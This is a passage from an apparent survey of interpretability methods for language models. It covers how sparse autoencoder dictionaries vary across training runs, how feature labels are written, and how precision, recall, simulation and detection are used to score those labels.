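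The training text is usually a large sample of web pages, and a concept that rarely appears in them may get no feature. Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a varied selection of activations works better than a random one. The varied selection gave labels that predicted activity better in 79% of matched comparisons, but it generally made reconstruction worse. It also favoured unusually long activation vectors, which were 29% longer than average in the smallest sample for Google's Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who judges dictionaries only by how well their labels score may therefore prefer one trained on unrepresentative activations.

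### The same activation in two dictionaries

Even with the layer, token and text settled, an activation does not determine its own coefficients. Take a network whose activations have only two numbers, and describe two of them in two dictionaries:

| Activation | Coefficients in {(1, 0), (0, 1)} | Coefficients in {(0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6)} |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 5 and 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 and 0 | 1.8 and 2.4 |

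Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. For example, 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 0). Since reconstruction error can't distinguish the dictionaries, the choice between them depends on sparsity, which in turn depends on the data. Let $p$ be the share of activations equal to (3, 4), with the rest equal to (3, 0). The average number of active features is $1 + p$ in the first dictionary and $2 - p$ in the second, so the second is sparser if more than half of the data are (3, 4).

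The usual SAE penalty adds up the coefficients instead of counting them. The average penalty is then $3 + 4p$ for the first dictionary and $4.2 + 0.8p$ for the second, so the second has the lower penalty when $p$ exceeds 0.375. If 40% of the data are (3, 4), the first dictionary has the lower average count, but the second has the lower average sum.

Suppose a researcher switches to a training text in which (3, 4) is more common, and the SAE learns the second dictionary instead of the first. The coefficients for (3, 4) change from 3 and 4 to 5 and 0, although the network and its activation are the same as before. A coefficient is like a town's map coordinates, which are exact for a given grid but change if someone rotates the grid. We can fairly call the coefficient an observation of the activation relative to a stated dictionary, but "only one feature is active here" is not an observation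 of the network, because the other exact dictionary has two active features at the same point.

### Same data, different random seeds

Real dictionaries have many thousands of directions, and SAE training can produce different sets of them even from identical data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 features, and both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

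Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger pair with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

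Some of the unshared features look meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have thought to look for the legal abbreviations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

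In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature in one SAE, how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the matching rule here is looser. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

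Although the directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, together they filled roughly the same region of the activation space. The two small dictionaries above are similar, since their axes differ but both cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 true features, of which 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the plane they spanned matched across runs more closely than chance would predict. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but some of those in GPT-2 may have another cause.

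More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Too little training is easy to overlook. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features matched the reference by a standard like Paulo and Belrose's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. In another dictionary trained on 5 million tokens, the closest match in the reference for a medical-words feature was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

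Žliobaitė has proposed a general standard for cases like these. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026), a *learned measurement function* is a mapping from observations to a quantity that comes from training instead of explicit design. One example is a thermometer calibrated by machine learning. Two such thermometers might both pass the usual accuracy tests and still disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, in which case it is unclear that either measures temperature. The measurement is *stable* if any two functions $m_1$ and $m_2$ from equally legitimate training runs satisfy

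$$m_1(o) \approx m_2(o)$$

for every observation $o$, in all conditions where the quantity keeps its meaning, apart from permitted changes of scale such as Celsius to Fahrenheit.

SAE training runs that differ only in their seed are a clear case of equally legitimate training, although Žliobaitė's subject is not SAEs. By this standard, a feature that rarely reappears across runs does not measure anything stable. Even a feature that reappears may not meet it, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. An activation of length 5 along the first direction has a component of only 3.5 along the second.

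### Dictionary size and sparsity

A larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately and draw finer distinctions. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Some splits may reflect distinctions that the model makes, while others may be a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents four languages with four directions and five topics with five more. Each text then needs two coefficients, one for its language and one for its topic. A dictionary with twenty directions, one for each combination, needs only one coefficient per text and so looks sparser, but it hides that the model handles language and topic separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one direction for every activation in the training data would reconstruct that data perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but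 it would not help researchers understand the model.

The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in where a broad feature activates. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "begins with the letter L" and (0, 1) for whatever else is particular to the word "lion". The activation on "lion" is (3, 4), and the activation on some other word with L is (3, 0). The dictionary {(1, 0), (0.6, 0.8)} reconstructs each activation with a single coefficient, so it is at least as sparse as both earlier dictionaries, whatever the proportion of the two words. But its feature for the letter L is now inactive on "lion", even though the activation still has a component of 3 in that direction. Researchers call this *absorption*, because the narrower feature now includes part of what the broader one represented. A deception feature could be inactive on a forged invoice for the same reason, if the dictionary also has a feature for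 forged invoices.

A dictionary that is too small reconstructs activations poorly and tends to merge things that a user would want to separate. Near-duplicate features and broad features with unexplained exceptions are signs that a dictionary is too large. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained from different random seeds agreed less as they grew.

Sparsity involves a similar compromise. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the SAEs accounted for 90% of the variance instead of 86%, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of the coefficients had a larger share of stable features (81% at a sparsity close to $k = 64$) but accounted for only 83% of the variance. A researcher studying individual features may reasonably accept the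 worse reconstruction, but one who wants to run the model on the reconstruction may not.

### When a reconstruction can stand in for the model

The percentage of variance does not show how much the missing part matters to the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal address this by running the model on the reconstruction and deriving a bound on the loss of the original model:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

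$R(M)$ is the average loss of the original model $M$ on new text, and $R(h)$ is its loss when it runs on a reconstruction limited to features that were active in an earlier sample of text. $\varepsilon$ is the average change in loss from reconstruction without that limit. The last term accounts for new inputs that need other features, where $\eta$ is the share of such inputs and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate these quantities on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error. They count the result as a meaningful certificate if it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

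The outcome for that model depended heavily on the layer. Its ordinary loss was 5.3 bits.

| Layer | Loss on the reconstruction (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Inputs needed for the stricter certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | No number is enough |
| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7% | No number is enough |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

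The difference arose partly because the reconstruction was less accurate in early layers and partly because later layers amplified the errors. GPT-2 Small showed much less variation between layers, so the pattern is not general. Some of the failure may also come from the test, which kept only a fixed number of the largest coefficients even if the SAE had not been trained that way.

The word "certificate" may suggest more than the method provides. Beating a uniform guess is a weak standard, and even at layer 30, the best case, the model's top prediction changed a third of the time. However, the bound is conservative, because $R(h)$ already includes most of the damage from reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ adds it again. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that they certify the reconstruction as a whole, not the meaning of individual features. SAEs trained with different seeds can reconstruct equally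 well with different features, so a good reconstruction cannot show that any particular feature is the right unit.

### Reading neurons directly

Researchers who study neurons don't need a dictionary, because neurons are already part of the network's structure. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and lists of "the neurons for X" have often failed to carry over between studies. Wilam takes no side on whether neurons or features are the better unit, but argues that researchers can turn a direct reading of neurons into a proper measurement. To do so, they have to state the population of inputs, a unit, evidence that the numbers come from the model, and the smallest change they can detect between stages of training.

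The method, which Wilam calls a *calibrated concept profile*, begins with generated prompts. To study Python's `for` loop, Wilam builds a set A of 720 short programs that contain one. Names, nesting, length and surrounding code vary at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. A set B contains the same word in other roles, for instance in a comment or a string. A set C of ordinary code shows how each neuron normally behaves at a given kind of position, with mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$. The profile has one entry per neuron:

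$$\text{profile} = \overline{\left(\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}_{A} - \overline{\left(\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}_{B}$$

where $x$ is the neuron's activation on the word and the bars are averages over each set. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop more than to the bare word by twice its ordinary spread.

Wilam then generates sets A and B a second time with new surroundings and computes a second profile. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two profiles, the distance

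$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

serves as the unit of noise. Nine checks follow, two of which can stop the procedure. One shuffles the prompts between A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. If either produces a profile as strong as the real one, nobody should interpret the real one.

Wilam built prompts for 188 elements of Python and ran them on OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons of this kind. The median cosine between the two profiles was 0.986, and all 31 elements that went through the two decisive checks passed by a wide margin. In 14 of the 16 cases tested at the end of pretraining, zeroing an element's top 5% of neurons hurt the model's predictions more than zeroing a random 5%. The profile can also be used to detect changes between versions of the model saved 1,000 training steps apart.

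The top neurons for the keyword `for` in a loop and in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list) overlap by only about a quarter. Chance would give an overlap of 5%, and repeating the same measurement would give 87%. A label such as "the `for` neurons" would therefore be too coarse.

Like an SAE, these activation profiles depend on the choices made in producing them. When Wilam changed the proportions of the prompts' logged properties, the typical profile moved by 2.34 noise units. Defining ordinary behaviour more coarsely changed which neurons were in the top 5%. For eight compound statements, including `for` and `if`, the surrounding code in set B did not match set A closely enough, so their profiles partly reflect that code. The noise unit is too small to use for confidence intervals because both rounds of prompts share the same basic program shapes, so Wilam calculates those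 intervals with a separate resampling method. The study covers one model and one programming language, and the reference files are not the model's training data.

Wilam measured how much these choices matter, which is an advantage over most SAE work. Researchers could do the same for features, and the reappearance rates of Gerasimov and colleagues are a step towards it. A dictionary can also find concepts that nobody has named, which the profile cannot, so Wilam regards the two as complementary.

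### Whether models consist of features at all

The units that both methods look for may not fully describe the network. There is good evidence that language models represent some things as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much bolder claim that a model computes only with such directions and that each stands for something people can understand on its own. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole model, and developers could check its features one by one for dangerous ones. Paulo and Belrose point out that hopes of verifying that a model will never lie seem to depend on such a decomposition.

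One difficulty is that the world can be divided into concepts in more than one way. "Dog" can be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and a network may not divide concepts where English does. Another is that some parts of a computation have a role but no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and an SAE might find a direction for a similar counter in a language model. Nobody could label that direction from the passages where it is active, because its meaning depends on how the rest of the computation uses it.

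A direction may also be the wrong shape for a feature. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a circle represents them better than a line. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if models contain such structures, SAEs trained with different seeds may split them into directions in different ways.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Styles of Mental Representation" that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched thousands of continuations, and no single variable holds the reason. Some knowledge must work this way. If a model recognised Arabic only by means of an Arabic feature, we would still have to explain what makes that feature activate on Arabic, and the explanation cannot always be another feature. A model's tendency to deceive might likewise arise from many small dispositions, without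 any direction for deception.

Disagreement between seeds is weaker evidence against the strong hypothesis than it first appears. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAEs disagreed about the features in the shared plane even though those features existed by construction. The stable features recur in almost every run and carry most of the predictive information, which supports at least the claim that some directions matter, but agreement among SAEs that share the same assumptions cannot show that nothing else is there.

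This matters more for some claims than for others. A researcher can find a direction related to deception and test its effects without assuming that the model consists entirely of features. But if she concludes that a model is not deceiving anyone because all of its deception features are inactive, she has to assume something close to the strong hypothesis.

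## Writing the label

To label a feature, researchers usually collect passages that activate it, mark the tokens where it is active, ask a person or a language model what they have in common, and shorten the answer to a phrase. Feldhus and Kopf trace the automated version to Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. Every step involves a judgement that the finished label doesn't show.

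### From passages to a phrase

The labeller starts by running text through the model and noting where the feature is active. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written labels for many open dictionaries, uses about 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens for this, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). That is about 3.2 million tokens, which is not much text for a rare concept. A feature for the rules of cricket might be active only on a few passages about baseball in that sample, so its label would be about baseball.

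The next choice is which activations to show the labelling model. Neuronpedia shows it the five passages with the strongest activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each feature's activations into four bands of strength and takes five passages from each. Passages with the strongest activations often look alike, which makes it easy to write a clear label, but the label may not fit passages with weaker activations.

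Marking the active tokens requires a threshold. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a label-checking model passages with brackets around the most active token and any stretch with at least 60% of its strength. A lower threshold would make more of each sentence look relevant. They also told the model that text after the marked token cannot have caused the activation, because a language model reads from left to right. Since the later text still helps a reader understand the passage, the reader can easily name the topic of the whole passage when the feature responds only to the marked word.

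Passages on which the feature is inactive would help narrow down the label, but the labelling model is often given none. They help more the more closely they resemble the active ones. If the active passages are about lying to colleagues, an inactive cake recipe rules out hardly any plausible labels, while an inactive passage about an honest conversation in the same office rules out "office life".

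Labellers can describe a feature only with concepts they already have. Feldhus and Kopf report that labels change with the prompt's wording and the labelling model, and that language models often give labels that are too broad. Kim and colleagues therefore compared labels from Meta, OpenAI and Google models and treated agreement as a sign of reliability, though they acknowledge that the models may share biases.

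Shortening a label discards information. Meng and colleagues limit labels to 15 tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model condense several descriptions of a feature into one, but the condensed versions did worse than the other combinations of descriptions in all their comparisons.

### Three labels for the same ten passages

Suppose that the ten passages with a feature's strongest activations are all about passengers whose flight will not leave. The cause is bad weather in four of them, a strike in three, a broken engine in two and a missing crew in one. The most active token is always "cancelled". A labeller could write "cancelled flights", "cancelled journeys" or "plans that fall through", and each label would fit all ten passages. They make different predictions about new ones:

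| New passage | "Cancelled flights" | "Cancelled journeys" | "Plans that fall through" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice grounds the evening plane to Oslo. | Active | Active | Active |
| A storm keeps the ferry in harbour. | Inactive | Active | Active |
| A couple call off their wedding. | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A clerk cancels a postage stamp with ink. | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

If the feature is active on the postage stamp and on nothing else in the table, all three labels are wrong, and the feature probably responds to forms of the word "cancel".

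If the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly are all about cancelled flights, the feature may still respond to cancelled journeys in general. It might have a coefficient of 9 on flights and 5 on ferries, for example, and its top ten would then contain only flights. Ten flights out of ten would favour the label "cancelled flights" over "cancelled journeys" if the passages were a random sample of those on which the feature is active. Let $q$ be the share of flights among passages about cancelled journeys. If the feature responds equally to all cancelled journeys, the probability that ten random passages are all about flights is $q^{10}$, which is about 0.001 when $q$ is one half. Because the ten strongest passages are not a random sample, a labeller has to look at weaker activations to choose between the two labels.

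Even then, the labeller has to decide how general the label should be for a feature that activates strongly on cancelled flights and weakly on cancelled ferries. "Cancelled flights" leaves out the ferries, while "cancelled journeys" hides the difference in strength.

### Labels from effects on the output

A feature also affects what the model writes, and its effects may suggest a different label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model becomes more likely to write about war. They conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A labeller would need to see both the passages and the effects to reach this label.

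They tested two ways of writing labels from effects. The first, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ as if it were the model's final activation and computes

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and $W_U$ is the table of weights that turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A labelling model then reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes very little computation, but it ignores whatever the layers between the feature and the output would do. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs 32 short random prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value, and gives the labelling model the tokens whose scores changed most.

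Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the labels using two tests. In the input test, another model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the feature is more active on average on the first five. This test is lenient, since all three labels for cancelled flights could pass it. In the output test, a judge model reads three sets of texts that the original model wrote, one with this feature amplified and one for each of two random features. The label passes if the judge matches it to the right set. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

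Labels from examples did better on the input test and labels from effects generally did better on the output test, in many cases by a wide margin. But the second advantage was small or absent in some dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Test | From examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | Input | 56.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 62.7% |
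| | Output | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | Input | 44.4% | 23.7% | 25.4% | 60.4% |
| | Output | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, feed-forward | Input | 39.7% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 50.2% |
| | Output | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 37.1% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of two to three percentage points. In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, labels from effects therefore had no detectable advantage even on the output test. Combining the evidence raised the pass rate on the input test in all three dictionaries. Some of that gain may come from longer labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that these give the sentence-writing model more chances to use a word that activates the feature.

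They also compared the labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. For 41 features, the label from examples and the VocabProj label were similar. For 23, the VocabProj label was more general, and for another 23, the two labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. One such feature was active on political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The labels for the remaining 13 features had no clear relation, so two labels can both pass and still give a reader quite different ideas of a feature.

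Effects can also provide evidence about features that have no examples. Researchers call a feature *dead* if no passage in their sample activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2-2B and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in feed-forward layers. In most successes, the prompt was only the start-of-text marker and one token, which is weak evidence that ordinary writing would activate the feature. Labels based on effects depend on the model's vocabulary, so they are poorly suited to features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

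### Labels from the direction itself

Meng and colleagues object that labels from examples describe what the examples have in common instead of what the feature represents. Their system, SAEVerbalizer, writes a label from the feature's direction without seeing any passages. It inserts the direction $\mathbf{v}$ into the activations of a language model while that model reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At each of the last four tokens of the prompt, the activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

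$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 0.2. The model then completes the sentence. Training adjusts the layers after the insertion point until the completions match known labels.

However, those known labels came from Neuronpedia, where a language model had written them from top-activating examples. SAEVerbalizer therefore learns to predict the label a language model would write from such examples. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it may inherit errors from these labels.

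After training on 48,000 features, the version based on Gemma 3 27B agreed with the existing label for 52.3% of new features in the main test set, compared with 1.6% before training. The test features had all passed a filter for clear patterns and fitting labels, so the rate for randomly chosen features could be lower. The judge model also counted two labels as agreeing if one included the other or they were directly associated, so "cancelled flights" would agree with "plans that fall through".

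A few selected cases suggest that the method does more than imitate. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever", the most active token in every passage that Meng and colleagues inspected. When they inserted two directions at once, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee". This makes it less likely that the model had only memorised a phrase for each direction.

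### Labels that fit the examples and fail elsewhere

Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B by hand, and the results led them to filter their training labels. In 155 cases, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The sample came from one large dictionary of about 262,000 features, and other dictionaries may do better.

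In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked more closely at individual labels. They tried to repeat the main results of Templeton and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs, using labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. Some labels matched their features' behavior well. The feature "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active on sentences closer to the topic. Features for sadness, for phrases such as "would have" and for lists also matched their labels.

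Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". A feature for Morocco was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals". Coffee is a far more common subject than coffins, so the labelling model probably saw only passages about coffee. The label would then have fitted all the evidence the model had, just as "cancelled flights" does for a feature that responds to the word "cancelled".

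Context caused other failures. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on the exposure setting of a camera. One labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison", so it seems to depend on the surrounding phrase rather than the drink. A feature labelled as about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. That label may describe the feature's strongest activations, but it doesn't usefully describe the rest.

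Labels can also fail to distinguish features. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". They chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded, after adjusting for differences in scale. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different parts of the same text. Ronge and colleagues stress that their examples are not a representative sample, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

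Kim and colleagues designed DECODE, a visual tool, to find out where such failures come from. It shows an expert a feature's passages next to three machine-written labels, and the expert diagnoses the problem. A label may miss a pattern in spelling or word form, as with "coff", or a pattern in context. A better labeller could fix either problem. If the passages have no coherent pattern, or if two features split one concept arbitrarily, the fault is in the dictionary, and rewording the label won't help.

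One expert compared passages from two features and found an arbitrary split that inspecting either feature alone would not have exposed. The first feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second was active only on "state", and the label "references to 'state'" was accurate for it.

Three experts used DECODE on a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Each gave about a hundred features a final diagnosis by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By the resulting estimates, labels adequately described 45 to 51% of the features, and 43 to 46% had no coherent pattern. Among the features the experts diagnosed by hand, however, only 18 to 24% had no coherent pattern. The hand-checked features were not a random sample, so the two ranges need not match, but the higher range depends mostly on the classifier.

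The classifier was also unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set that one of them had prepared with help from a language model. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's cases that were found with the share of reported cases that were correct, and averaged it over the five categories. The experts' diagnoses scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Cut-offs on automatic scores classed 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained.

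### Agreement between people

The experts who used DECODE agreed with one another only moderately well. Kim and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The pairs of experts scored between 0.48 and 0.66. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for instance, these values mean that they agreed on about 69 to 80% of cases. Only 33 features had final diagnoses by hand from more than one expert, so there was little direct overlap to compare. They differed mainly over whether a feature was well explained or had no coherent pattern, which means that they sometimes disagreed about whether there was anything to label.

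The order in which people see the evidence can also matter. Two of the experts read the passages first and formed their own idea of the pattern. The third started with the machine-written labels and later changed three diagnoses to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. At least one change had a reason, since the label contained the word "missing" and a closer look turned up phrases such as "citation omitted". A labeller who already has a word in mind can find real instances that others would overlook, but may also see it in passages that don't fit.

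A much larger study tested whether people can name features of image models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 377 participants about SAE features from six models. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heat maps of the active regions and an artificial image generated to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence.

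Earlier studies showed people images that activated a feature strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this test for two models but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the feature, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for the other, presumably because they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. The first model had seemed easier to interpret in the original study, at 83% to 80%, but the second model's score was further above its baseline. Weak examples help people choose a label, but in a test they can let people answer correctly without knowing what activates the feature.

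In the new clicking task, where 50 is chance, the typical score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model, so people could predict a feature's location fairly well. The heat maps used as the answer key are also estimates, but a second method of producing them gave broadly the same ranking of models.

Agreement on descriptions was harder to judge. Colin and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into a vector and compared the vectors from people who had described the same feature. The typical cosine similarity was between 0.43 and 0.52, which is hard to interpret on its own. However, models whose features people could locate also tended to have features that people described in similar ways.

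Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. Their average confidence was highest, at 3.68 out of 5, for the features of DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. Of the six models, DINOv2 had the lowest scores both for locating features and for agreement between descriptions.

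## Scoring the label on new data

If people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand a feature, a label needs a test that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. Researchers usually treat the label as a prediction of where the feature will be active, check it against the feature's coefficients on new passages, and summarize the results as a score. A label can score well even if the feature is inactive on most of the text that the label fits, so a score means little unless readers know how researchers calculated it and which passages they used.

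### Precision, recall and a broad label

In July 2024 the non-profit research group EleutherAI proposed viewing a label as a classifier, a rule that sorts text into two groups. Let $A$ be the set of tokens on which the feature is active and $L$ the set of tokens that the label fits. Three standard measures compare the two sets:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

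A label has low recall if it misses much of the feature's activity, and low precision if it fits many tokens on which the feature is inactive. F1 is high only when both are high. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision and low recall.

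Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 tokens through a model. The feature is active on 1,000 of them, the label fits 4,000, and 900 tokens are in both groups.

| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 3,100 | 95,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 900/1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900/4,000, or 22.5%, and F1 is 0.36. The label is much too broad, but other common measures make it look excellent. It is right about 96.8% of the tokens, although a label that fitted nothing would be right about 99%. To avoid rewarding such empty labels, researchers often give active and inactive tokens equal weight, which is called *balanced accuracy*:

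$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{900}{1{,}000} + \frac{95{,}900}{99{,}000}\right) \approx 93\%$$

The 3,100 mistaken tokens hardly affect this figure because they are only 3% of the inactive tokens. But inactive tokens are so common that these mistakes still outnumber the 900 tokens the label gets right by more than three to one.

F1 gives no protection if the sample itself is balanced. In a sample of 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive tokens, the label would fit only about 31 of the inactive ones, so precision would appear to be 97% and F1 would be 0.93. The researcher can correct for this if she knows how rare the feature is. With recall $R$, the share $f$ of inactive tokens that the label fits, and the share $\pi$ of all tokens on which the feature is active,

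$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

which gives 22.5% again. The catch is that $f$ is small, so she needs many inactive tokens to estimate it well.

If the label is "deception" and deception actually occurs on those 4,000 tokens, an auditor who uses the feature as an alarm will miss 3,100 of them. The label's precision is then the share of deception that the alarm catches.

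### Simulation, detection and marked tokens

Someone has to decide which tokens a label fits, and usually a language model does it. In the *simulation* method of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 reads a label and a text and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_i$ and the recorded activations $a_i$, where bars denote averages:

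$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A label's score is 1 if the predictions made from it rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. OpenAI reported scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that high-scoring labels could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because such labels describe only a correlation.

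Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with two simpler tests. In *detection*, a judge model reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature should be active. EleutherAI used 50 active passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. In *fuzzing*, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. This can expose a label that names a passage's topic when the feature responds to a single word. However, EleutherAI's judge did poorly at fuzzing, accepting most correctly marked passages but failing to reject the wrongly marked ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen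 and colleagues, 2024) later applied this approach on a larger scale.

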